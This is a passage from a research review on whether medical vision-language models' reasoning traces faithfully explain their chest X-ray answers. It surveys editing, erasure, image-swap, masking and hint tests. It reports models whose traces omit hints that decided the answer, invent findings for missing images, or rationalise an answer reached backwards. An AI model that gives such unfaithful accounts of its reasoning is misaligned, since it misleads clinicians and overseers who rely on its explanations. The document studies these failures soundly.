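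| Thinking (trained to reason) | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 |

The Thinking version gained far more from its trace, but without it the model got only 29% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The Instruct version, which is the same size and from the same family, got 62% right without a trace. The Thinking version may not have learned to answer without reasoning first. If so, it needed the trace to answer correctly partly because of its training, and not because the questions required written steps.

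In a separate check with no limit on trace length, the Thinking version typically settled on its correct answers at step 6 and its wrong answers at step 1. An early error, such as misreading the diagram, tended to persist, and later steps elaborated on it. If chest X-ray models behave the same way, a long trace would do little to correct a wrong first observation.

When a trace begins with its conclusion, truncating the rest can't show whether that conclusion determined the answer. CheXOne's central airway trace, for example, names the thickening in its first sentence. If cutting everything after that sentence left the answer unchanged, the later exclusions of an opacity, an effusion and an enlarged heart would probably have had no effect. Researchers would have to cut or change the first sentence too to test whether it determined the answer.

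### Corrupting a step and looking inside the model

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less certain of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured the model's preference for the correct answer before and after they corrupted a step. They start from the margin between the raw score of the correct token and that of its nearest competitor, and adjust it so that different models are comparable. Their measure is

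NLDD = (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace| × 100

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If corrupting the reasoning reduces the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the margin instead grows from 4 to 5, NLDD is −25, which means the model favors the correct answer more strongly when its reasoning contains an error.

Ye and colleagues also tried to keep the corrupted text natural by rejecting any version that differed from the original by more than two tokens in length or was much less predictable to the model. CoT-Mediate does not check predictability in this way.

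They tested three text-only models on 100 examples per task. The table gives the results for two tasks on which accuracy was 99% or 100%.

| Model | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

The models solved the logic puzzles about equally well, but DeepSeek-Coder's preference for the correct answer depended heavily on the trace, while Gemma's grew stronger after an error in the trace. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model uses its reasoning, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

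The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read information about the task from each model's internal states, which are the numbers inside it. On the logic puzzles, the probe recovered whether the conclusion was true with about 92% accuracy in all three models, despite their very different NLDD scores. In a bracket-matching task, a probe could read the depth of nesting from Gemma's internal states with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got none of the answers right. Information can therefore be present inside a model without affecting its output, so finding "blunt angle" in a chest X-ray model's internal states wouldn't show that the angle led to the diagnosis.

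The arithmetic scores need some caution because Ye and colleagues, after corrupting a step, also removed all the steps that followed. Either the error or the loss of the remaining calculation could have reduced the margin. They acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model relied little on the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough.

Removing the later steps also affects their claim about a "reasoning horizon", a point 70% to 85% of the way through the trace after which steps contribute little. The step numbers in their results put it anywhere from 63% to 100%. In the logic puzzles, the last step was the most influential for two of the three models.

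### Erasing a step from the model's parameters

The tests so far change the text that the model reads. Tutek and colleagues instead changed the model's parameters, to find out whether the knowledge in a written step is what the model uses when it answers without writing anything. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a trace, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They train the model to make the content words of one sentence less probable. They change only one type of layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts.
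3. They ask the altered model the same question and have it answer directly, with no trace.
4. They restore the original model and repeat the process with the next sentence.

If erasing any of the sentences changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful to the parameters. The prompt contains no edited text, so the model can't be following a planted error.

The main risk is that the answer changes because the training damages the model in general. To check for this, the researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. On average, 95% or more of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

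The experiments covered four text-only models and four sets of questions. Erasing a step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, while inserting a mistake in the text changed it in 16% to 65%. Erasure had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, erasure changed 39.6% of the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while inserted mistakes changed 16.2%. Tests that only edit the text may therefore underestimate how closely a trace matches the knowledge behind an answer.

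Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds too. An unchanged answer may mean that the trace was unfaithful, that the erasure failed, or that the model had another valid way to reach the answer. The figures cover only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, because the researchers could assume the same reasoning behind both answers only when they matched.

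People were poor at identifying which steps affected the model's answer. In a sample of 100 cases, participants rated how well a highlighted step supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Excluding steps whose erasure made the original answer more probable raised the correlation to 0.27. Participants rated individual steps in general-knowledge questions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to radiologists' ratings of causal support, but it is a reason not to substitute such ratings for an experiment.

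This method would be difficult to apply to chest X-rays. The model's parameters may store the general rule that a blunt costophrenic angle suggests fluid, but the finding that this patient's left angle is blunt comes from the image. Erasing the rule would also change the answers for other patients with effusions, so the check on other questions would fail even if the erasure had worked as intended. Tutek and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in a set of sports questions, many of which drew on the same facts.

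### What this leaves open about CheXOne

No one appears to have published a test that edits CheXOne's own reasoning traces to see whether its answer changes to match. Bhowal and Mahanta wrote in July 2026 that, to their knowledge, no one had done this with clinical details in any medical VLM's own reasoning before them. They tested only LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Zhang and colleagues support their claims about CheXOne's reasoning with ratings, automatic scores and accuracy.

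The evidence is mixed on whether CheXOne's answers would follow edits to its traces. CheXOne answers 94.7% of ReXVQA questions correctly without a trace, and Lanham and colleagues found that their model depended least on reasoning where it did best without it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. CheXOne's second training stage used this type of reward. But its first stage included millions of traces written to lead to the answer that followed, which may have taught the model to give whatever answer its trace supports. If so, its answers would follow most edits.

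Researchers could test whether CheXOne's answer follows its edited reasoning, because they can download the model and use prefix-forcing. ReXVQA's four-option questions would also make the incoherent class meaningful. In the central airway example, an edit could move the abnormality from the airway to a patch of white lung, which implies option B. If CheXOne then chose the enlarged heart, the edit would have changed the answer, but not to the one it implied.

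Radiologists would need to check the edits and the implied answers. The test should also include traces that stop before the conclusion, so the model has to draw its own, and the same questions with no trace. With those additions, the test could distinguish whether CheXOne copied its answer from the trace's last sentence, inferred it from the trace's observations, or would have given it without the trace.

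## Changing the image or adding a cue to test what the reasoning reports

Editing a trace shows whether its content affects the answer, but not whether that content came from the X-ray. To test that, researchers change the input instead by removing or replacing the image, masking part of it, or adding misleading text. They then compare the new trace and answer with the originals.

Take the invented question about a left pleural effusion again. The model writes that the left costophrenic angle is blunt and answers yes. A researcher then swaps the X-ray for one from a patient with sharp angles and no effusion, and asks the same question. There are four possible results:

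| Left angle in the new trace | New answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Yes | Neither the description nor the answer depends on the X-ray |
| Sharp | Yes | The description follows the X-ray, but the answer doesn't |
| Sharp | No | Both follow the X-ray |
| Blunt | No | The answer follows the X-ray, but the description doesn't |

In the first row, the trace correctly described the blunt angle in the original X-ray, but the angle did not determine the answer. The model would have written the same thing about a healthy patient. The word "blunt" in the trace might still have led to "yes", so this trace could pass an editing test but fail a swap test. In the third row, the model used the X-ray, but the answer may have come directly from the image rather than through the trace.

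### Visual claims with unchanged answers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) ran swaps like this on three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. One was the original model, and the other two had further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, as CheXOne's second stage did. Of those two, one was trained on 23,000 medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images.

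The test used 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The images in these sets range from microscope slides to scans, and there are no separate results for chest X-rays. Each model answered every question with the correct image, with a plain gray image, and with a random image from the same set.

The researchers counted a statement in the trace as a visual claim if it used the language of observation, such as "visible", "left" or "mild", and added something that was not in the question. Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate (HVRR) is the share of all responses that make a visual claim and keep the same answer after the swap:

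HVRR = P(visual claim and same answer)

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changes after the swap | Makes a visual claim | HVRR | Same answer, given a visual claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% | 68% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% | 74% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 70% | 43% | 60.9% |

The last column leaves out responses without a visual claim. In 100 responses, the model trained on images makes a visual claim in about 70 and keeps its answer in 43 of those, and 43/70 is about 61%. (The published 60.9% is the average over the four question sets.)

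This model also kept its answer in 60.2% of all responses, with or without a visual claim. So a reader who sees "consolidation in the left lower lobe" in its trace learns almost nothing about whether the answer depended on the image.

However, a model can be right to keep its answer. If the original and replacement X-rays both show an effusion, a model that reads both correctly answers yes twice, and HVRR counts the response as hallucinated. On yes-or-no questions where the correct answer is yes for half of the images, even a perfect model would keep its answer about half the time. The invented swap avoids this problem because the two X-rays have different correct answers.

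Randomly swapping the image can also make the question unanswerable. In one example, a chest X-ray replaced an abdominal CT for a question about whether the liver was normal. The model trained on images answered that a chest X-ray wasn't enough to tell. The model trained on text gave the same limitation, but then described the liver as normal in size and shape and kept its original answer.

On VQA-RAD, the model trained on images changed 29% of its answers after the swap, compared with 43% for the original model. But its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, while the original model's fell by 9. The image-trained model probably used the image on fewer questions but more effectively. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could explain its larger drop, but that seems unlikely because the swap did not change the text.

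### Different ways to take the image away

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, compares five conditions: the real image, a gray image, an image with its patches shuffled, no image, and a look-alike image with a different recorded answer. It adds a model called CORAL. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions from the same four sets.

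| Model | Real image | Gray image | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The model trained on images lost only 4 points when it had no image. Reinforcement learning on questions with images apparently taught it to answer many of them from the text alone.

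The same model's accuracy fell 12.5 points with a gray image, while the original model's fell 13 points with a gray image and 22 with no image. A gray rectangle is an unnatural input, so it may cause errors beyond those due to the missing information. The drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on what replaces the image, and no single replacement cleanly measures how much the model relies on the original image.

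For the first three models, the averages for real, gray and shuffled images match those in *Beyond Accuracy*, so the second paper is not an independent replication. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a shuffled image as a random image from the same set, while the second paper describes it as the original image cut into patches and rearranged. Rearranged patches keep some of the original texture, which a model could use to reach the same answer. If the published figures come from rearranged patches, an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model ignored the image.

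In separate tests, look-alike images lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the answer recorded for a look-alike may be for a different question about that image, so the original answer could still be right for some look-alikes.

CORAL's training added a reward for changing the answer when a look-alike replaced the image. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, but it kept its answer in 69.8% of cases when the image was shuffled, compared with 51.8% for the original. By this measure, it did not become more sensitive to the image, and Zafar and colleagues report the result as unfavorable to their model. CORAL answers without a reasoning trace, so these results can't show whether such a reward would improve written reasoning.

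### Findings described without an image

A model's accuracy without the image shows how much it can infer from the text. Researchers can also check whether its reasoning traces in the same test mention that the image is missing.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 60 multiple-choice questions chosen from an Italian medical exam. Each question had a clinical description, an image and five options. The models answered each question ten times with the correct image and ten times with a blank one.

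| Model | Correct image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

A high score with blank images isn't necessarily a fault, because the clinical description may be enough for a diagnosis. GPT-4o's larger drop came mostly from refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it doesn't show how well the model uses an image when it has one.

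The explanations are more worrying, because all four models described findings that weren't there. One question showed a chest X-ray with round opacities, which were ECG electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image instead, GPT-5-mini still described regularly spaced marks outside the lung tissue and chose the correct option, although its response included the words "NO IMAGE!". Only 8% of the questions were in pulmonology, so the overall results provide little evidence about chest X-rays.

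Sharma and colleagues asked four models to interpret "this CXR" step by step but attached no image. They had trained two of the models on CheXthought's human traces. The other two were Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking without that training and MedGemma 1.5. All four reported abnormalities every time, so training on reasoning from people who had looked at the X-rays did not teach the models to notice a missing image.

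The prompt implied there was an image, which probably made invented findings more likely. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading general-purpose models about images that were not provided, in 20 fields including medicine. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

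Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage reasoning" for cases where a model describes an image it was not given. They noticed no difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote with an image. A detailed description of an opacity is therefore not evidence that the model detected one.

### Answering ReXVQA without the X-rays

One experiment in *Mirage* is directly relevant to CheXOne because it used ReXVQA, the source of the questions in CheXOne's reasoning evaluations. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on ReXVQA's public training questions, without the images. On a held-out test set, it outperformed every leading VLM they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

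The questions and options must therefore contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. CheXOne could have learned the same patterns, because it started from a model of the same size and family and also trained on ReXVQA questions. Its accuracy, 94.7% without a reasoning trace and 96.2% with one, is thus weaker evidence that it can read the X-rays.

It also affects how to interpret the radiologists' factuality ratings. In the central airway example, CheXOne could have chosen its option by matching words, then written the finding in that option into its trace. If the option was correct, the finding would also be true of the X-ray, and a radiologist would rightly rate it as factual even though CheXOne hadn't used the image.

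None of this shows that CheXOne does so. Its developers could test this by running it on the same questions without the X-rays, and with X-rays for which a different option is correct. If it still scored about 96% without the images, its ReXVQA score would be almost no evidence that it can read X-rays.

Tests that remove the image should not tell the model that it is missing. In *Mirage*, models scored markedly lower when the prompt asked them to guess without an image than when it did not mention that the image was missing. A test that asks for a guess could therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

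### Masking the part that shows the disease

A more targeted test hides only the region of the X-ray that contains the abnormality. Sharma and colleagues blacked out that region and recorded how often each model still reported the finding, which they call the persistence rate. CheXthought-VLM was trained on human traces and cursor positions, and CheXthought-CoT was trained on the traces alone.

| Finding behind the mask | CheXthought-VLM | CheXthought-CoT | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MedGemma 1.5 |
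|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0% | 0% | 28.2% | 71.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 0% | 20% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Consolidation | 10% | 0% | 5.0% | 57.1% |
| Edema | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Pleural effusion | 20% | 10% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Pneumonia | 0% | 10% | 2.6% | 71.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 0% | 0% | 41.6% | 75.0% |
| Overall | 4% | 6% | 19.6% | 47.4% |

A low rate with the region masked is good only if the model reports the finding when nothing is masked. On other X-rays, CheXthought-VLM was correct on 54.3% of the abnormal cases and MedGemma on 59.0%. CheXthought-VLM's 4% rate with masking therefore suggests that its findings usually depend on the relevant region, while MedGemma's 47.4% suggests that many of its findings don't.

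Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right about only 4.3% of the abnormal cases in that comparison. It reported an enlarged heart in 0% of cases when the heart was masked, but this could mean that it seldom reports one even without a mask. Sharma and colleagues interpret the 0% as strong grounding in the heart region, but they would need the rate without a mask to support that.

The mask may also create false findings. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black patch at the edge of the lung could resemble a pneumothorax. This might partly explain the high rates for pneumothorax in two of the models. Some evidence can also remain outside the mask. For example, a large effusion can push the heart toward the other side of the chest, so a model could reasonably report a possible effusion even when the mask covers the fluid.

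The results for single findings probably come from few cases, because MedGemma's 71.4%, 57.1% and 14.3% match 5, 4 and 1 out of 7.

The same study tested whether the models' reasoning mentioned poor image quality. MedGemma's mentioned it for 20% of blurred X-rays, and the other models' for all of them. At low resolution, the rates were 90% for CheXthought-VLM, 62% for Qwen3-VL, 30% for CheXthought-CoT and 12% for MedGemma. A model that called every image poor would score 100%, so these rates should be compared with how often each model reports poor quality in clear X-rays.

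Sharma and colleagues also tested two of the models on series of X-rays from the same patient, shown in the true order and in reverse. CheXthought-VLM described the change over time correctly in 95% of cases in the true order and 87% in reverse. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 59% to 24%, so most of its descriptions of the reversed series were wrong, though they might have read just as convincingly.

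### Text that contradicts the X-ray

In a hospital, a model may receive a patient's history, an earlier report or a resident's draft along with the X-ray. Researchers can add misleading text of this kind and see whether the model's answer changes to match it.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked vision language models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR was normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original patient's diagnosis.

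| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Opposite X-ray, original text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The models mostly followed the text. With the opposite text, at least 66 of every 83 answers Gemini had right became wrong. The high scores in the third row mean that the answers hardly changed when the X-ray showed the opposite, so they don't indicate robustness.

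Relying on the text can be reasonable, because GPT-5 scored only 0.67 with the X-ray alone and a report can contain a radiologist's interpretation. But if someone filed a report under the wrong patient, the models would usually give that patient the wrong answer.

Irrelevant text had a smaller effect. Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or brain MRI. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5 but only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5.

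Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) made more controlled changes to 240 MIMIC-CXR cases in *MC-CXR*. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The researchers then rewrote the exam indication, the earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest the wrong finding, while keeping details such as location and severity. In other versions, they added a different patient's X-ray as the "earlier" image, or an arrow pointing away from the abnormality.

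Ten models chose among 12 labels. To separate the effect of misleading context from ordinary mistakes, the researchers looked at cases that a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone. On average, misleading text made 46% to 78% of those answers wrong, depending on the type of text, and misleading images and arrows made 36% to 62% wrong.

When text changed an answer, the new answer matched the suggested finding 74.6% of the time. When images or arrows changed it, the match rate was only 17.6%, not far above the 9% expected if the model picked one of the 11 wrong labels at random. The visual changes mostly made the models' answers less stable, rather than moving them toward a specific diagnosis as text did.

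The ten models included NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the NVIDIA model that imitates radiologists thinking aloud. It had the highest accuracy from the X-ray alone, but that was only 35.8%, or about 86 correct cases. A misleading preliminary note lowered its accuracy to 20.4%. Lee and colleagues made all the models answer directly, so their results can't show whether NV-Reason's usual reasoning would have mentioned the note or reduced its effect. Restrepo and colleagues also measured only answers.

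### Whether the trace mentions the cue

To test whether a trace reports a cue's influence, researchers have to check whether the answer followed the cue and whether the trace mentioned it. Suppose an X-ray shows no effusion, but a note in the prompt suggests one. If the model reports an effusion and its trace cites only a blunted costophrenic angle, the reader has no warning that the note may have determined the answer.

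*Position, Not Provenance*, which introduced CoT-Mediate, describes an earlier test of this kind on a chest X-ray model. The researchers added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, and checked whether the trace mentioned it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts, but for questions about colored shapes and everyday images, not medical ones.

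In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identifies a polygon as purple. When a text hint or marks on the image favor "red", the model answers red and doesn't mention the cue. The table covers 50 polygon scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues.

| Result | Misleading marks on the image | The same marks plus a misleading text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned it | 4 | 43 |
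| Followed the cue without mentioning it | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted the cue and mentioned it | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted the cue without mentioning it | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text hint cut silent errors from 40 to 6, which would look like a large improvement if only silent errors were counted, but total errors rose from 44 to 49. The model's reasoning mentioned the cues more often, but the model also followed them more often.

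A trace that mentions one cue can also hide the influence of another. Of the 49 errors made with both cues present, 35 had traces that mentioned only the text hint, and 8 had traces that mentioned the marks on the image.

Asking for more openness didn't prevent errors either. On 40 of the polygon scenes, a prompt asking the models to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues removed all six silent errors, but the total number of errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs with altered colors, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. Results varied across the four models, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that the results don't show how mentioning a cue affects the answer. The text hint may have been more persuasive and easier to mention than the marks.

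If medical models behave similarly, a trace that begins "the preliminary note suggests pneumonia" is useful to a radiologist, who can then check the note. But the trace doesn't mean the model weighed the note against the X-ray.

A trace that leaves out the note may still be true. The costophrenic angle may really be blunt, and the model may have answered yes because of it. Running the same X-ray without the note would help test this. If the model still answers yes, it didn't need the note, but if the answer changes to no, the trace left out something that affected it.

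## When a reasoning trace counts as an explanation

A radiologist who asks why a model reported a pleural effusion may want to know what in the X-ray shows that the patient has one, or what made the model report it. A trace can contain either answer without the other, but it needs both to explain the diagnosis fully.

### Four conditions

A trace that does so meets four conditions:

1. Its statements are true of the image.
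2. They support the answer.
3. They lie on the causal path to the answer, so changing them would change it.
4. It leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer.

The fourth condition is completeness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a trace to include only the critical causes of the conclusion, not every calculation inside the model. Suppose a model answers yes to the question about a left effusion only when it detects both a blunt costophrenic angle and a chest drain. A trace that mentions the angle but not the drain can meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth. A reader would wrongly expect the model to answer yes for a patient with a blunt angle and no drain.

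Barez and colleagues list slightly different conditions. A step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, which must be complete and should be sound. They call these conditions jointly necessary, but also say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

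Their list leaves out truth because they want to explain the model's output, whether or not it is right. In invented case B, there is no effusion, but the model misread a sharp angle as blunt and so answered yes. Its trace explains this mistake well.

### CheXOne's published examples

Zhang and colleagues publish several traces to illustrate CheXOne's "transparent decision-making process". One is from the comparison of two X-rays mentioned earlier, in which the draft report includes findings that the trace omits. The table compares each statement in the draft with the corresponding part of the trace.

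| Draft report | Trace |
|---|---|
| The sternotomy wires, which hold the breastbone together after surgery, are unchanged | The same |
| Lung volumes are still low | Low, but less so than before |
| No pneumothorax | No new or worsening pneumothorax |
| No pleural effusion | No new or worsening effusion |
| Atelectasis at the right lung base | Atelectasis, with no location |
| Normal heart size | Not mentioned |
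| Left lung clear | Not mentioned separately |

The trace fully supports only the first two statements. A patient can have an old, stable effusion without a new or worsening one, so "no pleural effusion" doesn't follow from the trace. The location of the atelectasis and the size of the heart must have come from somewhere else. CheXOne may have detected them in the X-rays, or it may have written "normal" because the word is so common in reports.

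In this case, reading the trace is enough to show that it doesn't account for the whole answer, although reading can't establish that a trace produced the answer.

In another example, CheXOne has to locate a "moderate right pneumothorax". The question gives the diagnosis, so the trace only needs to explain the position. It describes missing lung markings, a partly collapsed lung and a visible pleural line (the edge of the collapsed lung), and places the air in the upper and middle right chest. The answer is a box with corners at (20,13) and (45,45), apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. The box fits the description, because the patient's right side is on the left of a standard X-ray. But many other boxes would fit too, and the trace gives no reason for these edges.

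The trace also mentions a chest tube (chest drain). Doctors use one to let the air out, so its presence suggests that someone has already diagnosed a pneumothorax, but it doesn't show that there is still air in the chest.

Image classifiers are known to exploit this connection. In the data examined in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, and the classifier did far worse on the pneumothorax cases without one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives figures for this gap using the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

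| Pneumothorax classifier | All X-rays | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Earlier result on another dataset, NIH-CXR14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Models that combine images and text may have the same weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) used small classifiers to read the internal layers of MedCLIP, a medical image-text model. For X-rays with no pneumothorax, the classifiers reading the later layers assigned higher confidence to pneumothorax when a drain was present.

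A classifier can avoid this shortcut. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports one that performed about equally well on X-rays with and without chest tubes. It outlines the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax.

The example doesn't show that CheXOne used the shortcut, because the trace mentions the tube only as part of the patient's "current clinical state". The tube could still have affected where the model drew the box, since the tube is normally on the same side as the air. Researchers could test this by removing the tube from the image and checking whether the box moves.

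### The case against treating traces as explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg use a two-part system to illustrate how a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. One part makes a decision, and the other learns from human-written explanations to produce text that justifies it. This training makes the text plausible but doesn't ensure that it describes how the first part made the decision.

CheXOne is different because a single model writes the trace and then the answer. But CheXOne was trained on traces that another language model wrote to fit known answers, so it learned what a good justification looks like.

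Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), equates plausibility with persuasiveness and calls pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Experiments with hints later showed that traces can leave out what determined an answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too. The traces gave reasons for the chosen option, even when it was wrong, and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

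Such influences appear more often in newer models' reasoning traces, but far from always. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt and found it acknowledged in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Chua and Evans reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 in a different test, so the rate also depends on the hints and questions.

A trace can present a model's reasoning steps in the wrong order. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. In its trace, the model calculated 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to 0.8. A chest X-ray model could similarly decide on "effusion" first and then write a trace that derives the diagnosis from a blunt costophrenic angle.

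Barez and colleagues argue that researchers don't take the problem of unfaithful traces seriously enough. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought by how much they relied on it to explain models. In 21.7% of the papers, the methods or safety arguments would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was 40% among medical papers, but that is only 14 of 35, and the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 56%.

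The CheXOne paper is too recent to be in that sample. If every trace were unfaithful, its claim that reasoning improves interpretability would not hold, though its results on accuracy and reporting time would still be valid.

Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility scores and a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal activity. However, the sample was small, and the correlation appears to be across models rather than among one model's explanations. Larger models may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, even if a given model's most convincing explanation isn't its most faithful.

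### Whether a trace has to mention every hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to the first version (2025) of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that hint experiments count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model processes many things in parallel, and a short text can't include them all, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the trace a false account of the model's reasoning.

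They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models with text-only questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, the trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases for every combination of model, question set and hint type.

They then ran two other tests on those silent traces. One replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the other used the step-erasing method of Tutek and colleagues. For Llama-3.2-3B, erasing a step changed the answer for at least half of the traces the test could assess. Many silent traces therefore contained something that mattered to the answer. A trace can pass both tests and still be incomplete, because neither test checks for missing causes.

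A third experiment measured how much of a hint's influence went through the trace. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, *c* the trace it writes without the hint, and *c*ₕ the trace it writes with it. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = p(hint, c) − p(no hint, c)

indirect effect = p(no hint, cₕ) − p(no hint, c)

For example, suppose a note in the prompt suggests an effusion. The note makes the model describe a sharp costophrenic angle as blunt, and its trace doesn't mention the note. The probabilities in this table are invented:

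| Note in the prompt? | Trace | Probability of "effusion" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note: "sharp" | 10% |
| Yes | Written without the note: "sharp" | 30% |
| No | Written with the note: "blunt" | 60% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50. Most of the note's influence goes through the word "blunt", so the trace is on the causal path even though it doesn't mention the note.

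Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect on the answer, through the trace, that was significantly different from zero for all three models on every question set. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. This is good evidence that a trace can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. Part of the effect may come from copying, though, because a trace that ends by naming the hinted option gives the model the answer as well as the reasoning.

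Their argument from repeated attempts is weaker. They had each model answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, it was nearly 90%. They infer that many of the omissions reflect limited space. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

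1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

A radiologist normally reads one trace, not 16. The language model that checked the traces for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. According to human labels, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and more attempts give it more chances to be wrong.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can be informative, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. Both recommend further tests before anyone relies on a trace.

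The omission in the invented example matters to a radiologist whatever it is called. Checking the angle would show that "blunt" is false, but not that the note caused the mistake. If the note belongs to another patient, someone needs to find that out before it affects the next reading. A trace can also name one cue and omit another, as Rahimiakbar and colleagues found.

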